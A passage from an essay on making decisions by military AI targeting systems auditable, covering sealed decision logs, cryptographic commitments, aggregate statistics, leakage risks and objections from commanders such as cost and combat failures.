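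Delayed release lets the public examine the evidence. But it proves nothing until the release date, by which time the officers responsible may have retired and witnesses may have forgotten what happened. Officials may also ignore the date, as Smith found with sealed court orders. Frankle and colleagues address this by publishing the expiry date from the start, so that people know when to ask for release. A judge can still refuse, but the refusal is easier to challenge when everyone can see that the seal has expired. Even the complete file might not settle whether the officer's judgement was sound, because it shows the information she had but not her reasoning.

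Publishing totals carries little risk and can reveal patterns, such as officers approving nearly every recommendation. Marijan notes that states have disclosed even the approximate number of their nuclear warheads. But a total can't show what happened in any one case, and an average can hide bad ones. If officers spent 4 minutes and 50 seconds on each of 800 recommendations and 40 seconds on each of another 200, the average would be a respectable 4 minutes. Publishing the number of reviews that took less than a minute would be more useful, though it would not show whether the longer reviews were thoughtful.

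A single ministry can calculate these totals by ordinary addition. Multiparty computation would be useful in a coalition, where each ally could contribute its figures without revealing them to the others. The method guarantees correct arithmetic, but an ally could still enter a false number.

Automatic proofs work best for rules that a computer can check, such as a limit on the age of images. If armed forces adopt these methods, they may be tempted to replace rules about judgement with rules about dates and times. That would make compliance easier to prove, but it could cause the means–ends decoupling that Wijen describes, in which people follow rules that don't achieve their purpose.

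### Military objections and replies

The first objection is cost. Hashing and storage are cheap. If each decision record took up two gigabytes, 1,000 of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Installing glass boxes on existing weapons, certifying them and sending inspectors to visit them would be much more expensive. Zero-knowledge proofs about large AI models could also require a lot of computation, since the prototype built by Frankle and colleagues handled messages of at most 1,232 bytes. A military could reasonably start with a sealed log of decisions and leave proofs about the model for later.

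Leakage is a more serious concern. A commitment hides the content of a record, but its timing can reveal information. Frankle and colleagues worry that in a quiet district, criminals might change their behaviour as soon as they saw that a judge had posted an order. A burst of military entries could similarly warn an enemy of an attack. Lodging one root at the same time every day would avoid this. Future computers may also break today's codes. Some commitments, such as the Pedersen commitment, hide their content even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, and Frankle and colleagues recommend this level of protection where a leak could be catastrophic. But an owner with a powerful enough computer could open such a commitment to a false record. Inspectors could leak secrets too, which is a reason to limit how many see complete files.

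Commanders may also object that a log could fail in combat or delay an urgent shot. Jamming might cut the system off from the outside body for days, and an attack might destroy the computer that holds the log. The system can keep adding to its chain while offline and lodge the root when the connection returns, but the records have no outside protection in the meantime. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* examines a related design choice: whether a system confirms a decision before or after it has safely stored the record. Storing the record first adds delay, but if the system confirms first and then crashes, it could lose the entries an investigator most needs.

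A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles should fire first and complete the record afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such defences from their ban if a person supervises them, but would still require a sealed record. In other emergencies, officers could have a manual override that automatically logs each use. An inspector could then examine every override rather than a sample, and ask the officers who used it most often to explain why.
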